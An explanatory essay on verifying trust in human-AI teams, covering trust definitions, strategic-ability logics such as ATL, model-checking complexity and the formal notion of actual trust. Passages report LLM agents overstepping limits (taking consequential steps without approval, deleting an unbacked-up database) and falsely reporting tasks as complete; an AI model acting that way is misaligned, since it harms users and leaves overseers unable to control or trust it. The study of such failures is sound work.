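# Verifying trust in human-AI teams: how to check that an agent can deliver its task

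## Trust, reliance and what a check has to show

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do and does it. Some agents control machines such as delivery vehicles and drones. Many of the newest are LLM agents, which are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A task is work with a result that somebody wants, usually with conditions such as a deadline, a budget or files to leave alone. Delegation means handing over a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, and that it can run in any direction. A person can delegate to an agent, an agent can pass part of the job to another agent, and software can assign work to people, as ride-hailing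 platforms already do with drivers.

A mixed team is a group of people and AI agents that share work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by a US expert committee, points out that team members do not fully control one another. Each therefore has to judge whether the others can and will do their part. The party that relies on another for a task is the trustor, and the party it relies on is the trustee. Either may be a person, an AI agent or a group.

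### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trust" to mean several different things. In the strict sense, trust is the trustor's belief that the trustee will deliver. Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the trustee.

*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) gives an example that distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and reliance. A customer wants an autonomous delivery vehicle to bring five kilograms of groceries this evening. The vehicle has a good record, but its battery is nearly flat. The customer's trust is high because it is based on the record, while the vehicle's trustworthiness for this delivery is close to zero. If the customer books it anyway, that is reliance, and the groceries will be late.

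Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, put the link between belief and property into a formula:

T(x, y) = Bₓ(TW_y(x))

The trust of x in y is x's belief about how trustworthy y is towards x. The definition includes "towards x" because trustworthiness can depend on who is trusting. A driver has the same skill whoever the passenger is, but may not have the same goodwill towards every passenger. A person over-trusts by handing the wheel to a driver who lacks the skill, and under-trusts by walking when a good driver is available. The trustor can also be a machine. In a car that either a person or an agent can drive, the agent needs to estimate whether the person will drive safely to have a basis for deciding when to take over.

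How much people rely on an agent often doesn't match how much they trust it. The National Academies committee treats trust as one of several influences on reliance, alongside workload and people's confidence in doing the job themselves. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts but made little use of them, and made heavy use of AI systems that they trusted less, apparently because turning to a machine is socially easier. People can also be right to leave a task to a machine that does it worse than they would, if they have a more urgent job to do.

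Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added. They usually explain the added part by asking how a failure would feel. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes up Annette Baier's example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them. Karen Jones, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that people can only rely on machinery, but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". *Honesty and Its Limits* expresses more doubt that a tool can have commitments of its own. Whether a machine can betray anyone matters a good deal for blame, but much less to a customer who wants to know whether the groceries will arrive. For that purpose, it is enough to treat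 trust as a belief about the trustee.

### Warranted trust

A belief can be true by luck, so several authors ask for more than a belief that matches the facts. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no trust where the trustor sees no risk. For example, a user who already knows the answer to a question loses nothing if a model gets it wrong, so asking the model involves no trust. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that people always trust an AI system with respect to a contract, meaning an expectation, written or not, about what it will do, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract. A person can check the claim "This vehicle will bring five kilograms of groceries by seven", though it implies nothing about carrying passengers, whereas "This vehicle is trustworthy" is too vague to check.

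By their definition, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes the trust. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But the user would trust the model just as much if it were made worse behind the same interface, so the trust is unwarranted even when the model performs well.

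To test whether a user's trust in a system is warranted, an evaluator can measure that trust, change how good the system is (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with something that always answers correctly), and then measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

If someone secretly drains the vehicle's battery an hour before tonight's delivery, a customer who looks only at last month's record will be exactly as confident as before. By this test, the customer's confidence in tonight's delivery is unwarranted. Confidence in a looser contract, such as "vehicles from this firm generally turn up", may still be warranted, because a worse fleet would have had a worse record.

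Trust is warranted when it matches what the trustee can and will do, and does so for a reason rather than by chance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which only has to fit the facts. For example, a customer who trusts a vehicle because they like its paintwork, and happens to book it when it is fully charged, has appropriate but unwarranted trust.

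A check therefore has to tie the trustor's belief to the trustee's real condition, so that the trustor would have believed something different if the trustee had been unable to deliver. Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes. In the intrinsic route, the user understands how the system reaches decisions and finds that this matches how such decisions should be made. In the extrinsic route, the user relies on the system's behaviour, such as its results on a test or in earlier use. The paper compares a doctor who cites respectable studies with one who has a long run of correct diagnoses. Behaviour is evidence only to the extent that the cases evaluated resemble the cases still to come, so a run of deliveries on full batteries is weak evidence that the agent can deliver on an empty one.

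### Competence and willingness

Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness by capability. That is nearly enough for a model that only labels medical images, since it has no other tasks. But an agent with a queue of jobs can be capable of a task and still not do it.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, first set out their analysis of trust in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems, in which several agents act in one environment). In the later paper *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation" and break it into beliefs that the trustor holds about the trustee. The two main beliefs are competence, that the trustee can produce the result, and disposition, that it will actually do so. For a trustee with goals of its own, disposition means that it intends to produce the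 result and will stick to that intention. Their fuller list also includes the beliefs that the trustor needs the trustee or is better off relying on it, and that the trustee knows it can do the job.

Castelfranchi and Falcone separate trust into parts because people need to know where a probability comes from. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk, and they concede that he would be right if trust were only a probability. But a father worried about the young man walking his daughter home asks what the young man is like, not for a number, because anyone could use that information to estimate the danger.

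They do offer a number, built from the parts:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each term is the strength of the trustor's belief, between 0 and 1. "Opportunity" covers outside conditions and resources, and the other terms concern the trustee itself. To illustrate with invented figures, a customer who is 90% sure on every term has a degree of trust of only about 0.66. A vehicle that is able and willing but almost out of charge might score 0.1 for opportunity and 1 for everything else. A fully charged vehicle that is almost certainly promised to another customer might score 0.1 for intention and 1 for the rest. Both products are 0.1, so a trustor who sees only the product cannot tell whether the vehicle needs a charger or a change of schedule.

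The multiplication assumes that the beliefs are independent of each other, and this is doubtful. A vehicle low on charge is also likelier to abandon the trip halfway, so opportunity and persistence fall together. The formula is better as a list of what to ask about than as a way of computing an answer. (It is also debatable whether a battery is a resource or part of the vehicle's ability. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah count it under ability.)

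A trustor who trusts an agent highly may still decide not to rely on it. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a threshold for acceptable damage, because a trustor may refuse to delegate if failure would be bad enough, however unlikely it is. They also say to stop checking when the effort of gathering more evidence about the trustee would outweigh the improvement in the decision. Some users of AI agents have gone well past that point. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases an online forum user who watched over most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone.

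### Four questions and a second example

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings (2021) call a partnership trustworthy by design if its humans and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves around each other's strengths and weaknesses, and answer for their actions. In their disaster-response example, drones photograph the ground, people and software classify the pictures together, other people pick the places that need food, and more drones fly it there. If any of them fails, the food may not arrive. Ramchurn and colleagues doubted that the usual methods of verifying software would work for such teams. Those methods need a list of the system's possible states, each a complete description of the team and its surroundings at one moment. A team in a changing environment has endless possible states, and nobody can model precisely what a tired operator will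 do.

Two years later, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, at Southampton, proposed verifying what they called actual trust, which depends on what the trustee can and intends to deliver in the present situation, not on its history. In 2024, Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues from Southampton, King's College London and Utrecht developed the idea in *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* and the longer *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*.

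The vehicle shows which questions a check might answer.

- **Can it do the task now?** With this battery and this load, from where it is standing.
- **Does the trustor know that?** A charged vehicle round the corner is no use to a customer who has no idea what it can carry.
- **Will it do it?** It may be able, nearby and already committed to somebody else.
- **Has it done it?** This has an answer only at the end, when there are groceries on the step or there are not.

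A record of past deliveries is not a fifth question. It is evidence, sometimes good evidence, about whether the vehicle can and will deliver.

The vehicle is an easy case in one respect, because an engineer could write down a model in which only its charge, load, position and bookings matter. No one has a complete model of what an LLM coding agent can do when a programmer asks it to fix a software fault, since its behaviour comes out of a very large neural network and the request leaves most of the method open. Lee and See observed in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, that trust guides reliance when complexity makes full understanding impractical, as it does here.

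All four questions still apply to the coding agent. Its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once, is something like a battery. Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to look beyond reputation scores at the trustee's current state, including how full this window is. An agent that has used most of it on earlier work is less able to handle the next fault than its record suggests.

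An agent that can do what the programmer asked may still not do it. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent handled a task in ways its user did not expect. They excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, and still found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. In these posts, agents went beyond the request, took consequential steps without approval, or falsely reported an action as complete. Forum posts cannot show how common such failures are, so the researchers also questioned 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

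### Before, during and after

Tomašev and colleagues follow a delegated task from assignment through monitoring to verified completion, and the methods of checking fall along the same line.

| When | Method | Delivery vehicle | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Formal proof of ability | Some route reaches the customer on the present charge | The agent's permissions let it change the faulty file |
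| Before | Past record and credentials | Earlier deliveries, a safety certificate | Earlier fixes in the same project |
| Before | Tests | A trial run with a similar load | Practice faults with known solutions |
| Before | Matching capabilities to demands | Payload and range against weight and distance | Programming languages and tools against what the fault requires |
| Before and during | Self-assessment | The vehicle's own estimate of its range | The agent's stated confidence that it can fix the fault |
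| During | Monitoring | Position and charge on the road | Commands run and files changed |
| After | Inspection of the result | The right groceries, undamaged | The software's tests, and a person reading the change |

An agent can be checked long before a task or just before it starts. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah separate offline verification, which engineers do while they design the vehicle, from online checks of its battery and load against one customer's order. Offline verification shows that vehicles of this type are safe and generally reliable. Only the online check could catch the flat battery, and even that reading becomes out of date if the vehicle then waits two hours in the cold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat assessment as continuous, and want the delegator to be able to switch to another trustee partway through the task.

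The final check also depends on how the delegator defined the task before handing it over. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a delegator hands over a task only if someone will be able to verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it into smaller pieces until that is possible. For example, "Fix the fault" might become "make this failing test pass without changing any other file". For some tasks, inspection at the end comes too late however well the delegator has defined them. If the coding agent has deleted a database that nobody backed up, inspecting the result won't recover the data.

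## Ability: what an agent can bring about from where it stands

Whether a vehicle can deliver tonight's groceries depends partly on what "can" means. Akintunde and colleagues take their definition from a branch of logic that treats agents as players in a game. An agent can bring about a result if it has a way of acting that produces the result whatever everyone else does. Logicians call this strategic ability. The definition works very well for a question about a battery, but it needs more care when the agent lacks information, and it is an odd way to describe a team.

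### A model of the delivery

To check for strategic ability, an engineer first builds a model. Akintunde and colleagues use interpreted systems, in which several agents act at the same time and each has private information. In the example below, the agents are the vehicle, the customer and the environment, which stands for everything else that affects the outcome (here, only the road). The figures are invented.

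- Each agent i has a set of local states, Lᵢ, which contain all the information it has. The vehicle's local state is its place and its charge, such as (depot, 4). The customer's is "waiting" or "has groceries".
- Each agent has a set of actions, Actᵢ. The vehicle can wait, take the road or take the detour. The environment can open the road or close it.
- A protocol, Pᵢ, lists the actions available in each local state. The road costs 3 units of charge and the detour costs 5, so at (depot, 4) the vehicle can wait or take the road, but can't take the detour.
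- A transition function, tᵢ, gives the agent's next local state from its present one and the actions that all the agents take. If the vehicle takes the road while it is open, it reaches the customer with 1 unit left. If the road is closed, a barrier at the depot gate turns the vehicle back before it uses any charge.

A global state consists of one local state for each agent. The model also lists the possible starting states and the states in which each basic statement, such as "delivered", is true.

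Two global states q and q′ are indistinguishable to agent i, written q ~ᵢ q′, if the agent's local state is the same in both. For example, a customer waiting at home is in the same local state whether the vehicle has 4 units of charge or 6, so the customer can't tell these situations apart. Agent i knows φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true in every state that i cannot distinguish from the actual one.

### What a coalition can secure

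*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic that can express strategic ability. Older logics of time could describe what happens on every possible course of events, or on at least one. Alur and colleagues give the example of a computer whose processors share a memory. An older formula for this system required only that a processor could always get to read and write if all the other processors cooperated, which they call "collaborative possibility". The engineers wanted "adversarial possibility", meaning that the processor gets its turn whatever the others do.

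The basic formula of ATL is about a single step:

⟪Γ⟫Xφ: coalition Γ can make φ true at the next step, whatever the other agents do

A coalition is a group of one or more agents considered as acting together. The formula is true in a state if the coalition's members have a combination of actions that leads to φ whatever actions the other agents take.

For longer tasks there is an "eventually" form:

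⟪Γ⟫Fφ: coalition Γ can make sure that φ becomes true sooner or later, whatever the other agents do

This formula requires a strategy, which is a plan that fixes what each member of Γ does in every situation. The formula is true if some strategy leads to φ on every course of events that could follow. If Γ contains every agent, the formula means only that some course of events leads to φ, and if Γ is empty, it means that every course of events does.

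ATLK adds the knowledge operator Kᵢ to ATL. Akintunde and colleagues use a fragment of ATLK to build their trust operator, which combines known ability with intention.

### Four units of charge

Suppose the vehicle is at the depot with 4 units in its battery, which holds 6. The depot may have a charger, a robot that can add 2 units to a waiting vehicle in one step.

| What the road can do | Coalition | Deliver at the next step? | Deliver eventually? |
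|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | Vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| Always closed | Vehicle | No | No |
| Open or close at any step | Vehicle | No | No |
| Open or close at any step | Vehicle and environment | Yes | Yes |
| Open or close at any step | Vehicle and charger | No | Yes |

If the road is always open, the vehicle takes it and arrives with 4 − 3 = 1 unit of charge left. If the road can close at any step, the vehicle might still get through, but it can't guarantee this, because the environment could close the road every night and the vehicle doesn't have enough charge for the detour.

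A program can fill in the "eventually" column by working backwards. It starts with the states in which the groceries have arrived, then adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be one already on the list, repeating until there is nothing to add. For the vehicle alone on an unreliable road, the first round adds the depot with 5 or 6 units, because the detour works from there. The second round adds nothing because the vehicle can't raise its own charge, so the depot with 4 units is never added. With the charger in the coalition, the second round adds 3 and 4 units, the third adds 1 and 2, and the fourth adds an empty battery. From 4 units, the pair need two steps. The vehicle charges to 6, then takes the detour and arrives with 1 unit.

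The charger has to be in the coalition for this to work. If it is merely next to the vehicle, it counts as one of "the others", so it might do nothing.

Akintunde and colleagues define only the next-step form and leave plans with several steps to future work. By that form, the vehicle and charger can't deliver from 4 units, although they would need only one step more. In full ATL a modeller can put one ability inside another:

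⟪vehicle, charger⟫X ⟪vehicle⟫X delivered

This formula is true at 4 units. The two agents can act now so that, one step later, the vehicle can deliver without help. The "eventually" form has the opposite fault. It sets no deadline, so a delivery that is days late still satisfies it. To require delivery by seven o'clock, the modeller has to include a clock in the model.

An agent may also be able to do a task without others knowing it. If the vehicle had 6 units, it could deliver by the detour whatever happened to the road, but a customer who can't tell 6 units from 4 would not know this.

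### The locked safe

*Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) describes a banker who knows the code to a safe and a robber who doesn't. In the simplest version, the banker sets the code to 0 or 1 and walks away, and the robber then types a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one shuts the robber in the vault.

The safe looks the same to the robber whether the code is 0 or 1, so the robber can't follow a rule that depends on the code. But in ATL as defined so far, a strategy is any rule that assigns actions to states. Typing 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1 is such a rule, and it always works, so "the robber can open the safe" comes out true. Adding the knowledge operator doesn't help, because "the robber knows that the robber can open the safe" also comes out true.

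A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. The robber's rule is non-uniform. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that most logicians who work on the problem accept only uniform strategies. Under that restriction, before the banker sets the code, the robber has no strategy that is guaranteed to open the safe. "Type 0" fails if the banker picks 1, and "type 1" fails if the banker picks 0.

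Uniformity doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the banker has now set the code to 0. "Type 0, regardless of anything" is a uniform strategy, and it works. If the code had been 1, "type 1" would have been uniform and would have worked. Either way, the robber has a winning strategy. The robber had none a moment ago and got one simply by waiting, which Jamroga and Ågotnes take as a warning about this definition. The robber can work out while standing in front of the safe that a winning strategy exists, but not which one it is.

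Philosophers call knowledge that something exists de dicto, and knowledge of which thing it is de re. For strategies, the difference lies in the order of "every" and "some":

de dicto: for every state that looks like this one, some strategy succeeds from it

de re: some single strategy succeeds from every state that looks like this one

Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability. At the lowest, the agent might happen to behave in a way that brings the result about. At the second, it has a strategy it could carry out, whether or not it knows that it does. At the third, it knows that it has such a strategy, and at the fourth, it knows which strategy that is. A robber who has one attempt at a five-digit code is at the third level if he knows only that one of the 100,000 possible codes will work.

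Much of what people ask of a coding agent is like opening the safe. Nearly every software fault has some edit that would repair it, and anyone with permission to change the file, including the agent, can type that edit. Checking permissions can rule out an agent without access, but it can't show whether an agent with access knows which edit to make.

Akintunde and colleagues choose the weaker option in both respects, with non-uniform strategies and de dicto knowledge. Allowing non-uniform strategies does no harm as long as they consider only the next step, because an agent that acts once, from one state, cannot be inconsistent. The choice of de dicto knowledge does matter. Under their definitions, once the code is set, the robber knows that the robber can open the safe at the next step, even though a robber who guesses will end up locked in half the time. They mention the stronger reading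 but leave it outside the scope of their paper. The omission hardly matters for a vehicle that can read its own charge and has a map, but when a task consists mostly of working out what to do, the trustor mostly needs to know whether the agent has de re ability.

For a team, it also matters who knows the plan. Jamroga and Ågotnes replace the robber with a gang. If its members can talk beforehand, they only need to be able to find the right plan by pooling what they know. If they have to coordinate without talking, each needs to identify the same plan, know that the others have identified it, know that the others know this, and so on. In another of the paper's examples, a company hires consultants to work out a production plan. The company's staff need to be able to carry out the plan, but only the consultants need to be able to find it.

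They use a card game for two robots to show what can go wrong when agents don't communicate. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen, and each robot sees only its own card. The first robot can keep its card or swap it for the one left over. At the same time, the second can change the rules so that a queen beats an ace. The robots win if the first one's card beats the second one's. Every deal can be won, but when the first robot holds the queen, it has to swap if its partner has the king and keep if its partner has the ace. It can't see which card its partner has, so the pair have no uniform strategy that always wins. If it could, they would have one, even though neither robot's physical abilities had changed.

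### What memory does to the difficulty of checking

Suppose now that a wrong code just leaves the safe shut. If the banker doesn't change the code, a robber with a good memory can certainly open the safe by trying 00000, then 00001 and so on. A memoryless robber, who acts only on how things look now, will type the same code forever.

Logicians distinguish memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state, from strategies with perfect recall, which can depend on everything the agent has observed. Perfect recall gives an agent more abilities but makes them much harder to verify by model checking, an automatic, exhaustive test of whether a formal model has a stated property. The results below are for ATL, and most appear in a survey by Malvone (2023), *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*.

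| What agents observe | What they remember | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Nothing, or everything | Time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula |
| Part of the state | Nothing | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state | A fixed amount | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state | Everything | Undecidable |

The backwards method works when agents observe the whole state, because the program can choose the best action in each state separately. With partial observation, an agent must choose the same action in all states it can't tell apart, so the program has to consider whole strategies instead. An agent that can tell 20 situations apart and has 3 actions in each has 3²⁰ uniform strategies, or about 3.5 billion.

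Checking any one strategy is easy. The program deletes the transitions that the strategy rules out, then tests whether every remaining course of events reaches the goal. Problems like this, where a proposed answer is quick to check but may be slow to find, make up the class NP. Δ₂ᴾ is one level up, and contains problems that a program could solve quickly if it could call a solver for NP problems a reasonable number of times. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. Jamroga and Dix (2006), in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, proved that checking the abilities of memoryless agents is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, correcting their earlier claim that it was only NP-complete.

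Part of their proof shows why checking abilities is hard by turning logic puzzles into games. Suppose a puzzle's conditions are "x₁ is true or x₃ is false" and "x₁ is false or x₂ is true or x₃ is true". A refuter picks one of the conditions, and a verifier has to satisfy it by naming one of its variables and declaring that variable true or false. To stop the verifier from declaring x₁ true for one condition and false for the other, they make all the states in which it declares x₁ look alike. A uniform strategy then has to give x₁ the same value every time, so the verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the puzzle has a solution (here, for example, x₁ and x₂ both true). Any program that can check abilities can therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and no known algorithm solves them all quickly.

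Akintunde and colleagues cite the Δ₂ᴾ result for their own logic, but the part they use is easier to check than that result implies. It involves a single step with no uniformity requirement, so a program can simply try each combination of actions in each state that the trustor considers possible.

With partial observation and perfect recall, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every model, however long it runs. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, based on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea gave the first published proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They convert any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a game for three agents. Two of the agents are partners who try to keep the game out of an error state for ever, and each can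 see something the other can't. The third agent's choices split the game into many possible histories. Each partner has to act the same way in histories that look the same to it, and the proof uses this constraint to carry the contents of the machine's tape from one step to the next. The partners can succeed exactly when the machine never halts, and no program can decide in every case whether a machine halts.

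The proof needs two partners with different views. Alur and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable for one agent acting alone, at least in turn-based games, though the time needed can grow exponentially. Teams whose members see different things are therefore the hardest case for this kind of check, and most human-AI teams are like that.

Undecidability is less of an obstacle in practice because real agents have limited memory. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, proved that fixing a memory limit in advance reduces the difficulty to that of memoryless strategies. If the agents can use any finite amount of memory, the problem is again undecidable for three or more players. Malvone considers memoryless strategies too weak to describe what agents can do and perfect recall too strong, and discusses "natural" strategies as a compromise. These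 are short ordered lists of rules that a human teammate could also read, such as "if the charge is below 5, wait for the charger; otherwise take the detour". Some algorithms produce a plan as well as a verdict, such as the one in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies*, which searches through the uniform strategies and outputs a successful one if it exists.

Even the fast cases are fast only relative to the size of the model, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give over a million states. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an August 2026 paper about LLM agents that bargain with each other, describes ATL*, a more expressive version of ATL, as still the dominant language for specifying what multi-agent systems should do. The paper itself uses a method that needs less computation, in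 which software checks each message against fixed rules as the agents exchange it. This can catch a violation when it happens, but it can't show in advance that an agent is able to reach a deal.

### Guarantees and ordinary teamwork

Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, explain that a coalition's strategy has to succeed even against the "most damaging response" of everyone outside it. Modellers limit what those others can do, because otherwise a pedestrian could block a vehicle indefinitely and no vehicle would ever count as able to deliver. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025), for example, opponents can choose freely, but only from their protocols. A strategy that works "whatever the others do" is therefore guaranteed only against what the modeller has allowed them to do. If the modeller forgets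 that the road can close, the check will find that a vehicle with 4 units can deliver, but the customer may still not receive the groceries.

A modeller can also rule out endless bad luck by using the fairness constraints that Alur and colleagues allow, which exclude courses of events in which an agent forever neglects some action open to it. If the environment can close the road repeatedly but not forever, the vehicle can deliver from 4 units on its own by setting out again each time the barrier turns it back. Probabilistic versions of ATL relax the guarantee further and require only that the coalition succeed with at least a given probability.

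ATL still doesn't describe colleagues well, because it assumes that the members of a coalition carry out the joint plan perfectly and that everyone else might do the worst thing available to them. A charger that usually helps when asked fits neither assumption. In the model, the vehicle can't deliver if the modeller leaves the charger out of the coalition, and is certain to deliver if the modeller includes it. In practice, delivery is possible but not certain, and it depends on whether the charger will help, which a proof of ability doesn't address.

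Nesting one ability inside another gets closer to how teams work. Bulling and colleagues give the example of a football robot that must pass the ball so that a teammate can score. The passer has to ensure only that the teammate will be able to guarantee a goal. The researchers also found that the usual definition is flawed because, when evaluating the second ability, it treats the agents as if they had forgotten everything they observed earlier, even if the model otherwise gives them perfect recall. If the charger showed the vehicle the code for the customer's parcel locker during the first step, the vehicle could still count as unable to open the locker in the second step under the usual definition. Their alternative definition lets agents remember what they have seen, but it makes checking harder, even in the cases that remain decidable.

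Requiring a guarantee is a strict test of whether an agent can do something useful, but a lenient test of whether it can do harm. Suppose a coding agent can delete a database only after a person clicks "approve". The formula ⟪agent⟫F deleted is false because the person might refuse every time, so by this definition the agent can't delete the database. But if the person approves everything without reading it, the agent may well delete the database. Alur and colleagues point out more generally that a system may still break a rule when none of its components can break it alone. To show that the database is safe, an engineer has to prove that the agent and the person can't delete it even by acting together.

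## Actual trust: known ability joined with intention

A customer is justified in relying on a delivery vehicle only if it can deliver, the customer knows that it can, and it intends to. Akintunde and colleagues combine these requirements in their definition of actual trust. They contrast it with typical trust, which is based on an agent's past performance and reputation. A customer with typical trust expects the groceries because this vehicle usually brings them, while one with actual trust expects them because the vehicle has enough charge for tonight's trip and has accepted the order. The word "actual" comes from the theory of causation, where actual causality concerns what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of that kind.

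Some earlier logics of trust, such as those of Drawel and colleagues, require the modeller to list who trusts whom. Akintunde and colleagues instead work out who trusts whom from what the agents can do, know and intend, so trust can change from one state to the next.

### The definition clause by clause

The definition extends the kind of model used for the vehicle only by giving each agent j a set of intentions, Iⱼ. These are goals the agent has publicly declared, such as "delivered". An agent may declare a goal it can't reach, but it can't declare both a statement and its negation.

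The formula Tᵢ(Γ, φ) means "agent i trusts Γ to bring about φ". It is true in state q⁰ if, for every state qᴷ with q⁰ ~ᵢ qᴷ, coalition Γ has a strategy, and an action allowed by that strategy in qᴷ, such that for every state q¹ that can follow when Γ takes the action:

φ ∩ ⋂ⱼ∈Γ Iⱼ is nonempty and consistent, and φ is true in q¹

For a customer i, the vehicle as Γ, and "delivered" as φ, the parts work as follows.

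- **Every state qᴷ with q⁰ ~ᵢ qᴷ.** These are all the situations that the customer can't tell apart from the real one. If the vehicle would fail in any of them, the customer doesn't trust it.
- **A strategy and an action.** In each of those situations, the vehicle has some action that works. It can be a different action in each.
- **Every state q¹ that can follow.** The action has to succeed at the next step, whatever the road and all the other agents do.
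- **φ ∩ ⋂ⱼ∈Γ Iⱼ.** The task has to fit what the members of the group have declared.

The condition on intentions needs interpreting because φ is a single statement, while ∩ combines sets. The natural reading treats φ as a set with one member, so the intersection is nonempty only if every member of Γ has declared φ as a goal. Akintunde and colleagues also describe the condition in words, saying φ must be "consistent with each agent's intentions", which is weaker. For example, a charging robot that has declared only "the bay is clear" meets the weaker condition because it has declared nothing against the delivery, but it fails the formula because it hasn't declared the delivery as a goal. In Akintunde and colleagues' shorter paper, the formula requires only that the intersection be consistent. An empty set contains no contradictions, so even a group whose members had all declared against the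 task would satisfy that formula, taken literally. The analysis below uses the strict reading, which requires a nonempty intersection.

Intentions are the same in every state of the model, so the definition comes down to two separate tests:

Tᵢ(Γ, φ) = Kᵢ⟪Γ⟫Xφ, and every member of Γ has declared φ

Actual trust requires that the trustor knows the group can secure φ at the next step and that the group's members say they intend it. Checking known ability takes real computation, but checking intention only requires looking φ up in some lists.

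### A road the customer can't see

Suppose roadworks either close the road for the whole evening or leave it open, and the environment's local state records which. The road is actually open. The vehicle is at the depot with 4 units of charge and has declared that it intends to deliver. Driving the road uses 3 units, so the vehicle is able and willing. Whether the customer trusts it depends on what the customer can see from home.

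| What the customer can see | A situation the customer can't rule out | Does the customer trust the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flat battery, road closed | No |
| The road is open | Flat battery | No |
| The battery has 4 units | Road closed | No |
| Both of these | None in which the vehicle fails | Yes |

If the customer could see that the vehicle had 6 units of charge, they would trust it without knowing anything about the road, because 6 units are enough for the detour. Some customers would therefore need only an app that showed the charge, while others would also need a traffic report.

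The definition also lets an agent trust or fail to trust itself. If the vehicle can't see the road from the depot, then with 4 units it doesn't trust itself to deliver. (In the earlier Event-B version, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah ruled out self-trust altogether.)

Failing to trust is different from distrusting. The formula is false both for a customer who knows that the battery is flat and for one who doesn't know whether it is. The first needs a different vehicle, while the second could fix the problem by finding out more.

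This kind of trust can't be mistaken about ability, at least if the model is right. It requires the vehicle to be able to deliver in every state the customer can't distinguish from the real one, and that includes the real one itself. This is a major difference from Centeio Jorge and colleagues' definition of trust as a belief, since a belief can be false. A customer can still under-trust an able vehicle, as in the first three rows, but can't over-trust one that lacks the charge to deliver.

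A trusted agent can still fail to deliver. The definition requires that a successful action exist, but not that the trustee take it or know which one it is. Akintunde and colleagues write that the trustee must have enough information to foresee the consequences of the group's actions, but their formula includes only the trustor's knowledge. Suppose an accomplice knows that either 0 or 1 opens the banker's safe and has heard the robber declare an intention to open it. Under the definition, the accomplice "trusts" the robber even if the robber can only guess the code.

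### Adding members to a group

If a group can secure a result, so can any larger group that includes it. Suppose that Γ has an action that leads to φ whatever everyone else does, and that some new members join. If the original members take the same action and the new members do anything their protocols allow, φ still follows, because the original action guaranteed φ whatever those new members did. The same reasoning applies in every state that the trustor considers possible, so known ability also extends to the larger group.

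Trust doesn't extend in this way, which Akintunde and colleagues call non-monotonicity. Their proof uses three agents with these intentions:

I₁ = {φ, ψ}, I₂ = {φ}, I₃ = {¬φ}

Suppose agent 1 knows that agents 1 and 2 can secure φ together. Both have declared φ as a goal, so agent 1 trusts the pair. When agent 3 joins, the intersection of the three agents' declared goals is empty, so agent 1 doesn't trust the group of three, although it is just as able as the pair to secure φ.

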